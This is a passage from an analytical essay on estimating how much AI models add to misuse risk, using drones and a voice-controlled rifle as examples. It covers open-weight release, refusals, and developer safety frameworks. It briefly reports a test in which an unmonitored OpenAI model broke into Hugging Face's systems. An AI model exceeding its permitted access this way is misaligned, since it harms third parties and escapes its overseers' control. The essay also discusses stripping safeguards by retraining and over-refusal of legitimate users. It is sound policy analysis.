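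About 200 of the deaths came from two attacks in which the attackers used missiles as well as drones. Without these two, the average falls to about 0.47 deaths per attack. An analyst who used the higher average for a lone attacker with one small drone would be including the effects of military missiles.

These data help estimate severity and, roughly, the share of working systems that cause injury. A system that reaches its target may not hurt anyone, since some of the targets were oil facilities and ships. These data can't be used to estimate the share of people who get a working system, because they leave out failed builds, or the share who try, because nobody knows how many people wanted to attack and did nothing.

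Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The number of attacks peaked in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, but Haugstvedt attributes most of that year's attacks to Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and militias linked to Iran. Someone who only compared 2023 with 2022 could mistake the effect of a war for uplift from language models. Defences change as well. In an earlier version of the data, published in 2020, defenders had stopped only 21% of the attacks.

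The record is a weak guide to a lone attacker in a European or American city, because 91.3% of the attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa and organised groups carried out most of them. In the West, lone attackers have carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks since 2021, according to Vision of Humanity's *global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge*. Haugstvedt's statistics also do not separate drones flown by hand from drones that steered themselves, and they do not cover automated guns, so they offer no base rate for a machine like the voice-controlled rifle.

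Individual cases that involve AI do not fill the gap. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the planning. Even if this is true, the case does not show whether the teenager would have made the same plans without AI.

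### Attackers who already have a simpler method

A new way to cause harm adds no harm if the people who use it would have caused the same harm another way. Drones, for example, are often not an attacker's best option. The U.S. Air Force's *Miniature Menace* describes suicide bombings as usually much more effective than drone attacks, sometimes cheaper, and more likely to succeed. It adds that the drones available to groups that carry out such attacks have a short range, which usually keeps the operator close enough to be attacked.

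Casualty figures support the same conclusion. IEP's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 terrorist incidents in 2025, or about 1.9 deaths per incident across all methods. This is more than twice the average in Haugstvedt's drone data. The comparison is rough because the years and definitions differ and about half of the drone attacks targeted the military.

To allow for substitution, the analyst subtracts the harm that people would have done by the method they gave up:

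net added events = events added by the new method − people diverted to it × share of them who would have injured someone the old way

On the invented hard task, the model raises the number of people who try from 20 to 30 a year and adds 1.1 events. Suppose six of the ten newcomers would otherwise have used a simpler method that injures someone half the time. Diverting them prevents three events, so the total falls by 1.9 events a year. If none of the ten would otherwise have done anything, the total rises by 1.1.

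Substitution does not always cancel the added harm. A drone may appeal to people who would never carry out a suicide bombing, and it can reach places that an attacker on foot cannot. Someone too afraid of discovery to follow a neighbour through a park might be willing to send a drone. If software removed the need for the operator to stay nearby, drones would also lose one of their main disadvantages. Comparing how deadly two methods are does not show how often people switch between them, so an analyst without evidence on switching should estimate the added harm under several assumptions about how often it happens.

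### How much the answer moves

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a large error in one of them produces a large error in the result. A sensitivity check changes one input at a time and records how far the answer moves. For the easy task with more attempts, where the model adds 2.08 events a year before any allowance for substitution, the check looks like this:

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Events added a year |
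|---|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 1,000 | 300 to 3,000 | 0.6 to 6.2 |
| Share who try with the model | 3% | 2% to 4% | 0.3 to 3.8 |
| Share who succeed with the model | 88% | 80% to 95% | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Share of working systems that injure someone | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.5 to 5.2 |

The model adds no events a year if every input is at its lowest value, and 33 if every input is at its highest. Reporting the answer as 2.08 would therefore be far too precise. A more honest estimate is that the model probably adds a few events a year at most, depending mainly on how many people want to do this and whether more of them try.

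Of the inputs to the estimate of added harm, a trial of uplift measures only the success rate, which affects the estimate least. Even a perfect measurement of that rate would leave most of the uncertainty. Detecting a rise from 80% to 88% would take 329 people per group, according to the sample-size formula for the robot trial.

Published estimates can change just as much when their assumptions change. Anterola and colleagues calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. Nearly three quarters of this came from phishing and other common attacks, and the calculation assumed that AI gave defenders no help. If AI-assisted defence cancelled 75% of the harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The estimate is also proportional to the existing cost of cybercrime, which they put at $500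 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying both assumptions together gives a range of about $6 billion to $136 billion.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that many of their inputs are their own assumptions. Their main conclusion rests on the total exceeding $1 billion, which it does across this whole range. This is a good way to use a rough estimate, because a decision based only on that threshold would be the same at $6 billion as at $136 billion. The invented drone example can't support a similar conclusion, because its range includes zero.

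Checking the estimate against real events would take too long. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check a model of them against outcomes. The events in the drone example are less rare, but telling 5.28 a year from 3.2 with 80% power would still take about 15 years of records before the language model's release and another 15 after it. Telling 3.52 from 3.2 would take about 500 years on each side. Developers would have replaced the language model many times by then, so money for improving the estimate is better spent on finding out whether convenience makes more people try.

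## Deciding on open release and on limits to use

A developer has to decide how to release a model long before anyone could tell from injury records how much harm it adds. If the developer keeps the model on its servers, it can correct a mistake by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. Once it publishes the weights, the trained parameters that determine the model's behaviour, it cannot do either for copies people have already downloaded.

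### What changes when the weights are public

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open-weight models apart, the first of which is wider access. A developer can restrict who may download the weights, but this is hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and the weights leaked within weeks.

People can also customise an open model. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open models, explains that retraining a finished model takes far less skill, money and computing power than building one. A hospital can retrain a model to work with its own records, and someone else can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Hosted models carry some of this risk too, because some companies let customers retrain them, but the company can still see and limit what customers do.

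People can run an openly released model on their own hardware without sending data to anyone. This protects the privacy of a hospital's patients, but it would also keep a rifle builder's commands private. The developer also cannot recall the model after releasing it. The French company Mistral distributed one of its models through a file-sharing network that no single party controls, so no one could have taken it down afterwards.

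The last property is that the developer can't monitor use. Some monitoring may still be possible, because people often run large models on rented computers, and a company that hosts a particular model knows its customers are using it. Kapoor and colleagues think developers might work with such hosts to detect misuse. This oversight isn't possible when a model is small enough to run on a home computer.

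Model size therefore matters for both the rifle and the drone. Turning a spoken order into a direction for the rifle is easy, and a small model that people downloaded years ago can probably do it. Publishing a new and better model adds almost nothing to that danger. Writing all the software for a drone that searches a building is much harder, and only the strongest models come close. People are also most likely to run those models in a data centre, where a host might notice the misuse. For now, the models that are easiest to use unseen probably help least with hard projects, though this will change as small models improve.

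### What refusals and bans still achieve

When OpenAI closed the account of the engineer who built the voice-controlled rifle, he lost one way of giving the rifle commands. He could have replaced the service with a local model, or with older speech software and a list of phrases. The ban could not make the rifle safe, but bans and refusals can delay people, help detect them, or deter them from trying.

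The delay depends on the person's skill. An engineer with a working mount might need a weekend to connect a different model, while a beginner who relies on the model to write and connect everything might never finish without it. Researchers could measure this in the trial with the robot and the stuffed bear. Halfway through, they could cut off a random half of the people using the hosted model, let them switch to anything else they can find, and count how many still finish. This would show directly how well a ban works, but nobody seems to have run such a test.

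Detection may be more valuable than delay. A hosted service keeps records that can reveal a worrying project before the machine works, and the company can pass them to the police. But a company that can monitor its models doesn't always do so. In 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, with the aim of raising an alarm within 30 minutes, which adds roughly 20% to computing costs. This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by models rather than by customers, but monitoring customers also helps only if the company does it.

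Someone who knows that a company stores their requests may decide not to ask. This deterrence lowers the share of people who try, which was one of the inputs that most affected the earlier estimate of added harm. There is no good measurement of how often this happens, and anyone comfortable using a local model can avoid having their requests stored by a company.

Developers don't expect refusals to stop everyone. For example, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in one test of requests related to biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of attack. That may be reasonable for one layer of protection among several, but someone who keeps trying could well get through.

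Refusals also affect legitimate users, who far outnumber malicious ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a model for help with software that follows a person. Most want to film themselves skiing or make a robot carry their shopping, and 100 want to stalk someone. A filter that catches 90% of the stalkers and wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else would block 90 stalkers and about 20,000 other people. If 60 of the 90 stalkers then turn to another tool, the filter has stopped 30 stalkers and wrongly refused about 20,000 people.

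A broad refusal that also blocks legitimate users would be easy to justify for a weapon that could kill thousands, but it looks hard to justify for a drone that follows people, which anyone can buy. A narrower rule that refuses only when the user reveals a harmful purpose would stop fewer stalkers but annoy almost nobody. The same reasoning supports closing the account of someone who posts a video of a rifle under a model's control, since the chance of a mistake is tiny.

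Limits on use also hinder some researchers. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour online, including abusive posts, and needed a model without safety filters. Meta promises to reduce "over-blocking" in computer security and to give trusted customers access to capabilities that it withholds from the public. Vetting security companies in this way is feasible, but vetting hobbyists who own a drone would be much harder.

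### The dispute over open release

The case for open release depends partly on its benefits and partly on the weakness of the evidence against it. Open models let outsiders study how a model works, repeat an experiment after a company has retired its own product, and compete with a few large firms. In a summary of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe how MIT researchers found that an open model could help people obtain dangerous pathogens, and recommended against spreading model weights. The MIT study had no comparison group of people with only the internet. Later studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND included one, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better.

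Those null results were fair evidence about the models of the time but, as the later computer-based biology trial suggests, they are poor evidence about today's. The judgement that open models added little risk in finding software flaws is also dated. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is not an open model, but open models tend to catch up. Kapoor and colleagues had themselves warned that low marginal risk today doesn't prove the risk will stay low.

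Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put more weight on the fact that release is irreversible. They accept that open-sourcing has brought large net benefits for most software and AI. But they argue that some highly capable models could soon pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not open-source such models, at least at first. They recommend seeking the same benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers access without publishing the weights, or releasing models in stages.

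The two papers disagree more about what to do before the facts are known than about the facts themselves. In Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, one of Kapoor's co-authors hopes for a debate grounded in "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". That standard is sensible for a reversible decision, but it works less well for published weights, because people will go on retraining the model and connecting it to new tools for years. A developer has to consider at least the improvements that others could plausibly make.

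How much irreversibility matters depends on the worst that could happen, as the burden of proof does. Seger and colleagues' argument is strong for a model that could help start a pandemic, but fairly weak for one that makes it slightly easier to build a drone that follows people, because releasing that model by mistake would be irreversible but do limited harm.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) takes a middle position. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers restricting weights, monitoring the field while preparing to act, and simply promoting openness, and it recommends monitoring. It advises the government to collect evidence, set thresholds in advance,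 and track how long open models take to match the leading closed ones.

This was a reasonable response to weak evidence, and better than treating a lack of evidence as proof of safety. Its main weakness, which NTIA acknowledged, is that evidence of danger might appear only after a developer has released the model. A government can then restrict the next model but not the one already released. Monitoring therefore works best when capabilities grow in small steps, or when a danger shows up in closed models well before open ones catch up.

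### What governments did next

President Biden commissioned NTIA's report through a 2023 executive order, which was also the basis for the monitoring. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 still encouraged developers to release open models, in keeping with NTIA's advice not to restrict weights.

More of the binding rules have come from the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both. Both sets of rules mainly require developers to assess risks, reduce them and explain how, and neither bans publishing weights.

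These laws would hardly apply to a voice-controlled rifle. The severe harms in OpenAI's document include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A lone attacker with one home-made machine would usually cause far less harm, so preventing such attacks is left to ordinary laws on weapons and stalking and to companies' terms of use.

### How developers write marginal risk into their rules

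OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) determines which dangerous capabilities the company tracks most closely. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools and without the most advanced AI. The framework gives tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline. A harm can count as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could cause it. This careful definition avoids the mistake of calling a harm "already possible" just because an expert could cause it.

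A drone that finds a neighbour by itself might meet this criterion, because no documented case shows an untrained person building one with older tools. But the harm must meet all five criteria, and another is severity, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The drone falls far short of that. This high threshold keeps attention on catastrophes, but it also lets a company comply fully with its framework without examining a machine like the rifle.

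OpenAI compares a capability with the tools of 2021 when deciding whether to track it, but the framework's clause on rivals lets it compare its safeguards with a rival's when deciding how much protection to keep. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, since it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming the rival's release, and only under the conditions described earlier. The condition that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully is weaker than it looks, because the rival's release has already raised the risk, and a second release may then seem to add little.

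*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the standard for adequate safeguards "super vague". In August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra.

Meta has changed its test more noticeably. In Meta (2025), the first version of the company's framework, the most serious threshold applied if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two models each made an attack possible, neither would uniquely enable it, so the threshold might not apply to either. A lower threshold covered models that gave significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario, and Meta said it would not release those until it had reduced the risk.

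Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new version in April. A model now reaches the "high" threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, and Meta will then release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk. "Uniquely enable" remains only as one of two ways to reach the "critical" threshold. The new test is better because several models can substantially contribute to the same harm, and the test will count each of them.

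Meta also redefined "net new". The 2025 version compared a harm with what "existing tools and resources" allowed, which could include recently released language models. The 2026 version compares it with what existing tools allow without general-purpose AI. For machines built from vision and speech software, this is arguably a better baseline than OpenAI's example of 2021, because it includes improvements in older tools while still excluding language models. Consumer drones, for example, have improved since 2021 for reasons unrelated to language models, and a baseline of 2021 tools would count that improvement as the models' contribution.

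Some of Meta's cyberattack scenarios count a large saving in cost or time as a source of risk, even if the attack was already possible. However, Meta's framework covers catastrophes in only three areas, which don't include armed or tracking machines.

In October 2025, Anthropic's policy also had a clause on rivals, along with a promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defined its misuse thresholds by the additional harm expected from a model. All four companies therefore use marginal risk in some form, but a model that passes one company's test could fail another's.

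### Making an open model safer before release

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how a developer can apply marginal risk to open weights. Anyone who downloaded the two language models could retrain them, so before the release OpenAI's researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, as a determined attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that these versions did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high" threshold. They were perhaps slightly more capable in biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance what was available.

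OpenAI was right to test a retrained version, because testing only the model's normal refusals would have shown little about what people could do with the weights. Meta's framework now calls for similar training before an open release. The comparison is limited, though, because OpenAI measured what models could do rather than how many people succeeded with them. Also, "slightly more capable than existing open models" describes a small step from a baseline that other companies had been raising for years.

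A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 80% to 70%, and the developer's previous model scored 40%.

Removing data left the model 10 points weaker at hacking than it would otherwise have been but still 30 points stronger than its predecessor, so whether this counts as a success depends on the comparison. The method has an advantage for open weights because users can't simply switch it off as they might a refusal, although somebody could train the missing knowledge back in. But a model that is very good at programming will be fairly good at hacking too. The method would work even less well for a drone that follows people, since building one takes ordinary programming and robotics knowledge that thousands of harmless projects need.

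When a closed model reveals a new risk, the time left to prepare depends on how quickly open models catch up. The Singapore Consensus estimates that this takes several months, which leaves little time to act. NTIA wanted the government to track this sort of figure.

### Ten small steps

Comparing each release with the one before can hide a large total. Suppose that ten models come out one after another, and each raises the expected harm from some kind of misuse by 5% over the last. If R₀ is the harm at the start, the harm after n releases is

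Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 3rd | 5% | 16% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 8th | 5% | 48% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

Suppose there are 100 injuries a year, and ten model releases each raise that number by 5% over the level before it. There would then be 163 injuries a year. Each developer could truthfully claim to have added only 5%, and the ten releases might come from ten different companies within a year.

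A developer whose trials compare each model only with its predecessor will almost always find "no significant difference", even while the risk climbs. Suppose that 40% of people succeed at the start and that the whole increase in risk comes from higher success rates. By the sample-size formula for the robot trial, detecting the first step, from 40% to 42%, would take about 9,500 people in each group. Detecting the total rise after ten releases, from 40% to 65%, would take about 60 in each group.

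A *rolling baseline* compares each model with the best one already available. NTIA used one when it counted only risks "over and above" those of weights that developers had already released. It is the right comparison for estimating how much harm withholding a particular model would prevent. In the example, the tenth release takes the total from 55% to 63% above the start, so withholding it would prevent about eight injuries a year, not 63. A rolling baseline causes problems when people use it to judge whether the overall situation is acceptable.

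A *fixed-date baseline* compares every model with the tools of a chosen year, as OpenAI's 2021 example does. It shows the full 63%, but makes the tenth developer look responsible for all of it. Testing against it also gets harder every year, as old tools disappear and researchers struggle to find volunteers who can work without AI. Meta holds the kind of tool constant instead of the date, which solves part of this problem but still requires a comparison group without language models.

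With a *cumulative limit*, somebody decides in advance how much total increase is tolerable and keeps a running total across releases. If the limit were 25%, the first four releases would total 22% and be acceptable, but the fifth would exceed the limit by raising the total to 28%. The fifth developer would have to add safeguards, keep the weights private or wait until better defences had brought the total down. This is the only one of the three that directly prevents the drift.

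It is also the hardest to run. A single company can't enforce a limit on its rivals, so a government or a group of companies would have to administer it. Developers might rush to release before others use up the allowance, and the fifth developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the first. Nobody can withdraw an open release later to make room under the limit. Estimates of harm are also currently too rough for steps as fine as 5%.

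Until those estimates improve, developers could at least show the drift by publishing a comparison with older tools alongside the one with existing models. This wouldn't require agreement on an exact limit.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers who want to publish weights often argue that withholding one model changes little if equivalent models exist. They are often right. If people can already download a model that is just as useful for the harm in question, a second one adds risk only by being cheaper, better known or easier to run.

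If no equivalent exists yet, withholding the weights prevents harm only until one appears. The harm prevented is roughly the extra harm per year multiplied by the length of the delay in years. In the invented hard task from the estimate of added harm, a model added 1.1 events a year. If a rival would publish an equivalent model in three months, keeping the weights private would prevent at most about 0.3 events (1.1 × 0.25), and fewer if the hosted version helped some of the same people. The benefits of an open model could easily outweigh preventing a harm of this size.

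A three-month delay can do far more good when defenders use the time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", in which companies can use advanced models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same capabilities. This is a good argument for delay in computer security, where one repair can protect millions of machines. The argument is weaker for a drone attack in a park, because no software update protects a person from a drone. Delay would help there only if manufacturers or the police could use the time well.

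The reply is weakest when every developer relies on it, because together they produce the whole increase in risk. How long one company can delay an open equivalent by holding back also depends on what the others do. If the leading developers all held back, an open equivalent might take a year to appear instead of three months. OpenAI has called for leading developers to act collectively, alongside government measures, to keep safety work in step with capabilities. But an American agreement would not bind Chinese developers, and without them it would have little effect on open models.

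Agreements about future releases would have little effect on the rifle, because the speech software and small models that could replace OpenAI's service are already on people's computers.
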